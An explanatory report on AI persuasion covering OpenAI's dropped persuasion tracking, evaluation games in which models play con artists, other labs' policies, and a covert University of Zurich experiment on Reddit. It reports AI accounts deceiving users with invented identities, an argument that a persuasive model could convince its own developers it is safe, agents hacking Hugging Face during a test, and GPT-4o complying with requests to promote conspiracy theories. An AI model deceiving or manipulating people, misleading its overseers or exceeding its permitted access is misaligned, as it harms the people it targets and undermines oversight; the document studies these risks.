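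Voting is also a poor match for what these experiments measured, even though the petitions were political. Voters have to act days or weeks after the conversation, without the chatbot present and after hearing from the other side. In all three experiments, people could act within minutes, while the AI's arguments were still fresh.

None of the three studies followed up with participants later. That matters little for a single donation, signature or purchase, but more for a shop or bank that wants customers to return. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated conversations could make the chatbot more persuasive by building trust, or make people more sceptical as they learn what it is doing.

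## Developers' own tests and the decision to stop tracking persuasion

Outside researchers usually test a model after its release, when it is too late for the developer to hold it back. In December 2023, less than two months after Altman's post, OpenAI committed to testing models for persuasion before release and withholding any that scored too high. It ended that commitment sixteen months later, having rated no model above the limit.

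### Four levels of persuasive ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was a policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. The four tracked categories were persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, such as tricking people into revealing a password.

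OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the strongest kind of human persuasion that the model could make almost effortless to produce. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast.

| Level | Persuasive ability | What OpenAI thought it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Equal to a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
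| Medium | Equal to typical human content, such as a reputable newspaper's opinion piece or a conversation with a random person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Equal to a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, extraction of secrets and interference with democracy |

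OpenAI (2023) planned to rate each model before and after adding safeguards. A Low or Medium rating brought no restrictions. If a model was rated High before safeguards, OpenAI would protect it more strictly against theft and would not release it until safeguards had brought the rating down to Medium. One possible safeguard was limiting access to trusted customers. If a model was rated Critical, OpenAI would also stop making it more capable until safeguards had brought the rating down to High.

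The gap between Medium and High is very large. OpenAI didn't define "country-wide change agent", but the phrase suggests someone like the leader of a national movement, whose influence comes from followers, fame and years of work as well as from words. It would be hard to compare a chatbot with such a person in an experiment. A model that was more persuasive than every professional canvasser in a typed conversation would be far above the examples given for Medium but might still fall well short of High. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative and expected to refine them.

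OpenAI used the word "superhuman" only for the Critical level, at which it would have had to withhold a model. On most readings, Altman's prediction could therefore come true without AI reaching that level.

### How OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI published its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, it ran experiments on people's political opinions. Some participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it, and others read articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in 3 of 12 comparisons. Under thresholds it had set in advance, OpenAI rated the model's text as marginally Medium. It rated GPT-4o Low in the other three categories it tracked.

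GPT-4o was less persuasive by voice. In a study of more than 3,800 Americans, its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, and OpenAI rated the voice mode Low risk for persuasion.

#### ChangeMyView

Later system cards relied on cheaper tests. One used ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models write replies to existing posts, and human raters scored those replies and real users' replies for persuasiveness. It reported the result as a percentile:

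percentile = chance that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human reply

A score of 50 means AI and human replies are equally persuasive. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 38. In the o1 system card of December 2024, OpenAI put GPT-4o and its o1 reasoning models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. It said a score above 95 would be clearly superhuman, and that no model had reached that level.

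The last few points on this scale are harder to gain than they look. If AI and human scores both follow bell curves of equal width, then:

AI's average lead, in standard deviations = √2 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to the percentile. A percentile of 85 implies a lead of about 1.5 standard deviations, and 95 implies about 2.3. To move from 85 to 95, the AI's lead over the average human reply would have to grow by more than half. Disagreement between raters makes this harder because it adds random variation to the scores and pulls every percentile towards 50. A model could stay below 95 for years while becoming considerably more persuasive.

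The test also measured how persuasive a reply seemed to raters, whether or not it changed their own minds. GPT-4o's replies ranked far above most human ones on ChangeMyView, but in OpenAI's own experiments on opinions, the model was no more persuasive than professional articles. The human baselines differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a high percentile doesn't imply a large effect on opinions.

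#### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI's other two tests were games between language models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and the other is told that a stranger has just given it $100. The con artist tries to get a donation without revealing its real aim. OpenAI recorded how often the con artist got any money and what share of the total it got.

These two scores can differ widely. Suppose a con artist asks for $3 and gets it in 57 of 100 conversations. Its success rate is 57%, but it has collected only $171 of the $10,000 available, or 1.7%.

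In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword, usually a common word such as "wave". The model loses if it says the word first or if the partner guesses the word.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the company's best model at getting a payment, succeeding 57% of the time. It often asked for only two or three dollars, so it collected less money than some weaker models. It won 72% of its MakeMeSay games.

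These games are quick to run and useful for comparing models. They are poor evidence of how well models persuade people, because the target was another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. A model trained to be helpful may hand over imaginary money far more readily than a person would hand over real money. In Diplomacy, a program that had practised on itself did badly against bots with human habits, which is another reason to be cautious about applying these results to people.

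#### What the ratings covered

OpenAI rated o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, as it had GPT-4o. Those ratings may have understated what a determined user could achieve. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for each kind of misuse. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses companies' safety practices, reported in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI ignored this promise, as well as a promise of independent audits. The later British experiments, in which a reward model made open models about a third more persuasive, suggest that such tests could have raised the scores noticeably, but not enough to make GPT-4o a change agent.

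### The release that OpenAI limited

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT. The tool searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI said in the system card that it would not yet offer the underlying model through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It wanted to study risks such as personalised persuasion at scale, although it thought deep research was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass propaganda.

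The framework did not require this, because it allowed the general release of models rated Medium. OpenAI took the precaution while it worked on better tests, and this was the clearest case of persuasion affecting how the company released a model.

It was also odd to hold deep research back from the API, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 there two days after publishing that system card. GPT-4.5 was much faster than deep research and, in testing, got payments from its victims more often. Deep research models reached the API in June 2025, after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

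### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the first framework with version 2. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria before it becomes a tracked category:

1. The risk is plausible, so that OpenAI can identify how the capability would cause severe harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
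3. It is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories but dropped persuasion. It also left persuasion out of its new "research categories", which were for capabilities that did not meet the criteria for tracking but that OpenAI wanted to study and might track later. These included nuclear and radiological threats and abilities such as autonomous replication, where a model survives and copies itself without human help.

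OpenAI explained briefly that the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit. It also thought that many persuasion problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It did not go through the five criteria one by one.

#### How persuasion fares against the criteria

Severity is the best reason for excluding persuasion. A manipulative argument that swings an election does great damage, but that damage isn't measured in deaths or dollars. It would lead to thousands of deaths only through further events, such as the winning government starting a war, and each added step makes it harder to say that the model caused the harm.

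However, OpenAI's definition of catastrophe had hardly changed. The 2023 definition also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI tracked persuasion under it. OpenAI did not explain why risks it had described as "controlling nation-states" no longer met the definition.

Persuasion is also hard to measure. OpenAI had several persuasion tests, but none of them closely tracked the chance of severe harm. A model's percentile on Reddit is weak evidence of whether it could decide an election. Nuclear capabilities are hard to test too, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, but it kept them as a research category.

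The "net new" criterion could support arguments for or against tracking persuasion. States and parties spread propaganda long before 2021, but the criterion includes cost, and a personal conversation with every voter would once have been very expensive. Chen and colleagues' estimates of the cost of persuading a voter suggest that AI makes persuasion cheaper more than it creates a new kind of threat.

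Finally, persuasion can cause lasting harm even though it looks remediable because most measured effects fade. When GPT-4o persuaded people by voice, the effect had almost disappeared within a week. But an election result stands even if voters change their minds again, and a person who has sent money to a fraudster may never get it back.

### What took the place of tracking

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three replacements for tracking persuasion: rules for the models' behaviour, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI said it would also keep studying models' persuasive and emotional effects. It also supported C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, and bills on the same subject in Florida and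 California.

All of these could reduce harm, but none requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is. Investigators can close the account of a propaganda group they catch, but they will find it much harder to notice a campaign volunteer who asks for one good argument at a time. Records of where an image came from do little to limit persuasion in a text conversation, where users often know they are talking to an AI.

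OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The early 2025 version includes a rule against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The experiments on personalisation suggest a weakness in that wording. Tailoring a message adds little to its effect, so an untargeted message that works on everyone could be the greater concern.

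OpenAI later used broader wording in its *Model Spec* (2025), published that October. The document commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That wording would cover a mass campaign with one generic message. OpenAI's models have differed in whether they follow such a rule. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly refused or argued the other side, but the older GPT-4o had complied.

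### The argument over the decision

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, made the fullest case against the change. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the first framework, partly because other companies' frameworks left it out. He agreed that society has to deal with many of the milder problems. But he thought that society could not cope with a model at the Critical level, however it responded, and that even a High model was too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others.

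Mowshowitz's main objection was that people can remedy a harm only if someone notices it and wants to stop it. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people, including its developers, that nothing was wrong, and in particular that it was not very persuasive. He thought this problem would begin well below the Critical level.

The argument is logically sound, but it applies to abilities far beyond any that researchers had measured. In the experiments, about half of the listeners who initially opposed an ordinary policy still did not support it after talking to AI. An AI that could not persuade those people would struggle to persuade a whole safety team to disregard its test results. Mowshowitz's more practical point was that a company has to measure a risk long before it becomes dangerous, which holds even if the danger is many years away.

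Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, called the change an example of the technology sector's hubris. She argued that persuasion could be an existential danger to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her argument is a good criticism of relying on a single severity threshold, though it supports protecting those groups more than it supports limiting model releases.

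Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception as models became more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a possible pattern of companies dropping risks from their policies just as their systems come close to posing them. The persuasion scores of OpenAI's models had risen from the 38th percentile to the 80s within a few generations, but had not visibly approached the High risk level. Neither Etzioni nor Bogen offered evidence of OpenAI's motive.

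An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He considered persuasion hard to test before release, and vaguer and less clearly harmful than a risk like chemical weapons. The same ability can be used to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk someone out of one. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side, but noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

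AI Lab Watch also supported the removal, in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It was not very worried about models that change people's opinions, and somewhat more worried about manipulation and deception. The old category had combined these concerns. The new research categories still cover some forms of manipulation and deception. "Undermining safeguards" includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee a model, and "long-range autonomy" includes social engineering when a model needs it to carry out an attack. The effort to measure how well models persuade the public disappeared altogether.

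### Whether the decision fitted the evidence of April 2025

By April 2025, outside experiments had found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people in single messages, possibly more persuasive in short debates, and able to weaken conspiracy beliefs. OpenAI's own experiments had found GPT-4o no more persuasive than professional writers, and less persuasive than people when it used voice. None of these results came near the persuasiveness of a country-wide change agent, so OpenAI had good reason to believe its models did not reach the High level.

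The large British study of conversations and the contests with expert persuaders came out after the decision, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not knowing their results. The results would not have settled the matter anyway, because an average lead of about 4 points over elite debaters, though impressive, does not qualify a model as High under the 2023 definition.

The decision to stop measuring is harder to defend. A low score is a reason to release a model, but it is weak evidence about the next one. In February, OpenAI delayed a product to improve its tests because it considered them inadequate. In April, it dropped the requirement for the tests without publishing better ones. The two games needed no human participants, so cost is a weak reason for dropping them.

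The research categories would have suited persuasion well. OpenAI created them for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and promised to develop tests for these capabilities and share summaries of the results where feasible. Persuasion had a vague top level, weak tests and rising scores. OpenAI could have kept studying it as a research category while accepting that it did not belong among the risks that block a release. Mowshowitz reports getting the same recommendation from o3, the OpenAI model that came out just after the new framework, though this is weak evidence.

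A smaller loss was the Low and Medium levels, which Version 2 abolished for every category because OpenAI said they had played no operational part in its work. Only High and Critical had in fact triggered any action, but outsiders could use the old ratings to see roughly how risky OpenAI considered a model. Without a rating or a required test, the public depends on academics to find out how persuasive OpenAI's models are. Academics usually test them months after release and without access to the versions that lack safeguards.

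### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's policy, in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Winsome Marketing quotes this definition but mistakenly credits it to OpenAI.

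This threshold is easier to test than "country-wide change agent", because a researcher can choose a high-stakes subject and measure what people believe and do. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their study. They also counted manipulative tactics, which OpenAI had not done in its tests. Harm on a severe scale is still hard to test, because no experiment with a small bonus can show it. Google DeepMind concluded in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached the threshold. That is compatible with the study's finding that the same model changed some beliefs and choices.

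In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published tests of persuasion and deception in the first Gemini models. For example, a chatbot tried to convince paid participants to click on a suspicious link or give away some of their earnings.

Anthropic measured persuasion in its 2024 study of written arguments but did not make it a condition of release. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need at each level of danger, the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky, but did not think anyone understood the ability well enough to include it in the policy's commitments. OpenAI had said something similar about its own thresholds in 2023 but had included persuasion anyway.

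Meta influenced OpenAI's decision indirectly, through its Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI said had partly informed the five criteria. Mowshowitz attributes to Meta the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. Meta's framework concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. xAI, by contrast, reported a score on MakeMeSay, OpenAI's codeword game, in its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, after OpenAI had dropped its own requirement to test persuasion.

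### The European code and OpenAI's second framework

The European Union brought the subject back through regulation. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft, which no longer required testing for disinformation and threats to democracy but made it something companies could choose to consider.

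The final version, published in July 2025, was stricter. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories have to assess for their most capable models, alongside loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories are supposed to set measurable tiers of risk and evaluate their models against them.

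OpenAI signed the code, so it had to address persuasion again. It did so in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in the EU and California. When introducing the document, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. The Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own policy.

The two frameworks set different thresholds for severe harm. For legal purposes, OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A fraud or panic that a model helped spread could conceivably meet the lower threshold and fall far short of the higher one.

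The governance framework, however, contains very little on manipulation. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but it sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the subject is so new as a systemic risk. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

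OpenAI published four levels of persuasion in December 2023 and rated at least four models on them before it stopped tracking persuasion. The levels were crude, but the company could have revised them or explained why they had failed.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, especially for influence operations. This is right for some risks. A pre-release test can measure how persuasive a model is, but only monitoring can show who uses it, how many people they reach, and whether anyone pays attention.

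OpenAI can monitor conversations on its own services, but it can't see what people believe after reading a leaflet written with its model. Monitoring for malicious customers would also miss the accidental persuasion that Altman described to Cowen, in which a model nudges millions of users in the same direction without anyone misusing it. An experiment that measured users' opinions before and after ordinary conversations could detect such a bias before release, if the sample were large enough.

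### After the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, two events unrelated to persuasion gave OpenAI reason to rethink its safety policies. During a test, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

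The plans were about containing models, monitoring their activity and gathering stronger evidence that they behave as intended. They did not include persuasion. OpenAI did say that it would watch for deception and train models to be more honest about their own actions, abilities and limits, which covers part of the old persuasion category. But this work is meant to stop models from misleading the people who supervise them, and a model that is honest with its supervisors could still be extremely good at changing voters' minds.

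OpenAI rated Astra without waiting for a new framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that had moved persuasion out of that framework. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted developers to write structured safety arguments before continuing any major training run of the kind that had gone wrong. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, takes a similar approach, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring inside the company, and protection against misuse after release.

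On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged, so the commitment against targeted or scaled manipulation remains. CNA also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully live up to the new text. A persuasion test before release would be one way to measure how far they fall short on manipulation, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not required one since April 2025.

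## Evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments

There is little evidence so far about whether AI changes minds in ordinary use, when nobody pays people to listen. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who tested AI on Reddit users without telling them.

### The covert test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI had used for its own tests. Users who change their mind, even partly, award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them, and the team measured how often its comments earned one.

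The team described the experiment in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also saw another model's guesses about the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

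| Source of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for that gain runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the result is consistent with the small gains in earlier experiments but too imprecise to confirm them.

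The accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, in 42.9% of them and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Burtell and Woodside had expected AI's lack of personal experience to be a handicap, but these accounts invented experiences.

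Nobody knows how much the invented life stories helped, because three-quarters of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or research. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI relied on such sources more than human commenters did. The success rates therefore apply to AI that could use both facts and invented stories, which is realistic for a propagandist but not for an honest campaign.

#### The objections and the withdrawal

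The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that telling users would have made the study impossible, and that people came to the forum to hear arguments against their views.

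The moderators replied that users had not agreed to be experimented on, and that the researchers had manipulated people instead of observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, wrote on Bluesky that it was one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Another researcher, Sara Gilbert, worried that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people, which could ruin the forum.

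The safeguards also look weak. The researchers said they had checked that every comment was harmless, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* lists an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the experiment then went beyond these.

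The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the project, saying that it yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university then announced an investigation and said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

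#### How far to trust the results

The team preregistered the experiment and randomised the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison between them is fairly sound. The comparison with humans is much weaker because the human comments were not randomised and include hasty, low-effort ones. The AI also skipped posts that required recent knowledge.

The researchers also discarded more than half of their data, analysing only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to because the rest were later deleted. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the success rates. But even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate, so deleted posts alone probably don't explain the AI's lead.

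Outsiders can check little more than this. The released comments come from 1,515 discussions, well over the number in the draft, and have no labels showing which were personalised or which model wrote them. The draft also never went through peer review. It is reasonable to believe the AI's comments did better than a typical comment, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

The draft puts the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of regular users and the 98th percentile of "experts", who had already earned at least 30 deltas. GPT-4o scored much lower in OpenAI's test on the same forum, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, and a good writer's reply will often lose to a random one by chance. The Zurich team compared average success rates, which removes most of that luck, so the same advantage produces a higher percentile. This weakens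 Linch's argument that the gap between the two results is a sign that laboratory tests understate what AI can do.

The posters also came to the forum to hear opposing arguments. The experiment shows that AI can persuade unpaid people who want a debate, but most voters and customers need encouragement to join one.

### What attention costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into two required steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen's team tested acceptance in two experiments with more than 10,400 people, and used real advertisements to estimate the cost of getting people to receive a message.

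In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that US states charge their residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained five weeks later. Half of the chatbots claimed to be human and half identified themselves as AI, which made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the concern that AI's advantage depends on people not knowing they are talking to an AI.

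The second experiment covered three policies and used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. A newer Claude model again did no better than the videos, and did slightly worse on one of the two measures.

If a chatbot and an advertisement persuade equally well, the cheaper one is whichever costs less to put in front of people:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

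To estimate the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. A lasting effect of 5 percentage points means one new supporter for every 20 conversations, or about $74 per supporter.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
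|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, same but with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the videos because the researchers assumed that chatbots would keep far more of their laboratory effect in the real world. They asked 12 experts what share of a video's effect would remain when it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the videos and assumed 100% for the chatbots.

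With the researchers' other figures, the sum for advertisements simplifies to:

cost per persuaded voter = $1 ÷ share of the laboratory effect that survives

At 1% this gives $100, but at the median expert's 14% it gives about $7. Advertisements are cheaper than every chatbot method if they keep at least a little over 2% of their laboratory effect. The researchers acknowledge that they made assumptions unfavorable to advertisements and may have overstated the chatbots' effect, partly because paid participants engaged more than people who came through Meta's platforms. Their figures are better read as rough bounds than as evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

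All of these calculations also count each new supporter of a policy as a gained vote, although people can change their mind about tuition fees and still vote for the same party.

#### Reaching a whole electorate

When the researchers offered a $1 reward, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that share by a lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives about 0.04 percentage points per person who saw the advertisement, almost the same as the 0.05 percentage points that the researchers assumed for a video. The chatbot's effect on each person who talks to it is a hundred times the effect assumed for the video, but fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement started a serious conversation.

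The reward can't go to everyone, either. The survey platform had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain roughly 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain perhaps 57,000 supporters, if people responded to it as they had to a university's advertisement.

Better models can persuade more of the people who talk to them, but they don't increase the share of people willing to talk. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a follow-up with 19,145 participants, four models from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, by about half, the chatbots' cost would fall from $48–74 to roughly $32–49 per supporter.

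Chen's team cites an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. The companies that own these chatbots, and anyone else who can influence their answers, already have those users' attention, so they can reach each one at almost no extra cost.

### Influence operations and hidden accounts

Governments and propaganda groups can avoid the cost of advertising by posting under false names. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of groups that used language models to write comments and create fake personas for covert campaigns. Some of these campaigns failed to attract much of an audience, which is evidence that being able to produce good writing does not guarantee readers.

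Developers' reports of AI-assisted influence campaigns show that such campaigns exist, but they are weaker evidence of how common the campaigns are or how well they work. Developers can't see what someone does with an open model on a private computer, and the operations they catch may be the clumsiest. Likes and shares show whether a campaign found an audience, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

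The Zurich accounts posted for four months on a forum full of people who enjoy picking arguments apart. According to the draft, no user suggested that AI had written the accounts' comments. The public found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment.

An openly artificial account was less successful on YouTube. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested an AI that checked facts in videos about dieting and masculinity and posted comments to start a debate. YouTube removed many of the early comments, and the researchers thought this was because they contained links or admitted that a bot had written them. Some later comments got likes and sympathetic replies, but one viewer wrote only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The test was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed. It suggests a problem for regulators, since moderation that penalises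 disclosure gives people a reason to hide their bots.

Automatic detection is not yet much help in finding AI persuasion. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scanned 223,775 comments and found that machine-written text had not grown faster in communities where people seek information than in other communities. The detector used for the main estimate could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments, and the comparison would miss any growth that was equal in both groups of communities. The result is therefore some evidence against a large increase in AI answers in information-seeking communities, but it is no evidence against the presence of a few hundred well-disguised political accounts.

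### Election campaigns

Forecasts that AI would transform campaigning in 2024 did not come true. Simon and Altay mention a Democratic report which found that AI never dominated that year's US campaign as predicted.

By 2026, political campaigns widely used AI. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* cites a survey in which 87% of US campaigns and strategists said they used it. That figure shows little about persuasion, because it doesn't distinguish drafting emails with ChatGPT from sending a chatbot to argue with voters. Campaigns have also become quieter about using AI as public concern has grown, so journalists may miss some uses.

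Some candidates were more interested in influencing what chatbots told voters. Run for Something, a group that helps people stand for office, built a system to track what chatbots say about its candidates. One candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise his race as a real election. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that chatbots would have a source to use. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates increasingly ask how to improve what AI says about them. He recommends that they appear on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which chatbots draw on heavily.

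This avoids the attention problem, because the voter starts the conversation. It may also be more persuasive than a campaign's own chatbot, since the voter has no obvious reason to suspect bias. But nobody has measured how many votes it changes. The Denver case is mostly about whether a chatbot has any information about a candidate, which matters in an obscure local race but hardly at all in a presidential one.

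### Persuasive techniques in everyday conversations

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques when someone just wants information or advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered a simulated user who replied in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. The researchers generated 6,000 conversations, instructing the models to persuade in some of them for comparison, and had another model label the techniques.

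The models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, although they had not been told to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (choosing which side of an issue to emphasise), in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies. Only 63.4% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts contained any of the techniques. People appealed to logic less often than the models did, and used negative emotions or their own experience more often.

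The near-100% figure depends on a very broad definition, under which explaining why the sky is blue by giving reasons counts as an appeal to logic. Longer replies also have more room for techniques than short comments. The audit shows that everyday answers use the same techniques that worked in persuasion experiments, especially giving reasons and evidence. No real people took part, so it can't show that the answers changed anyone's mind.

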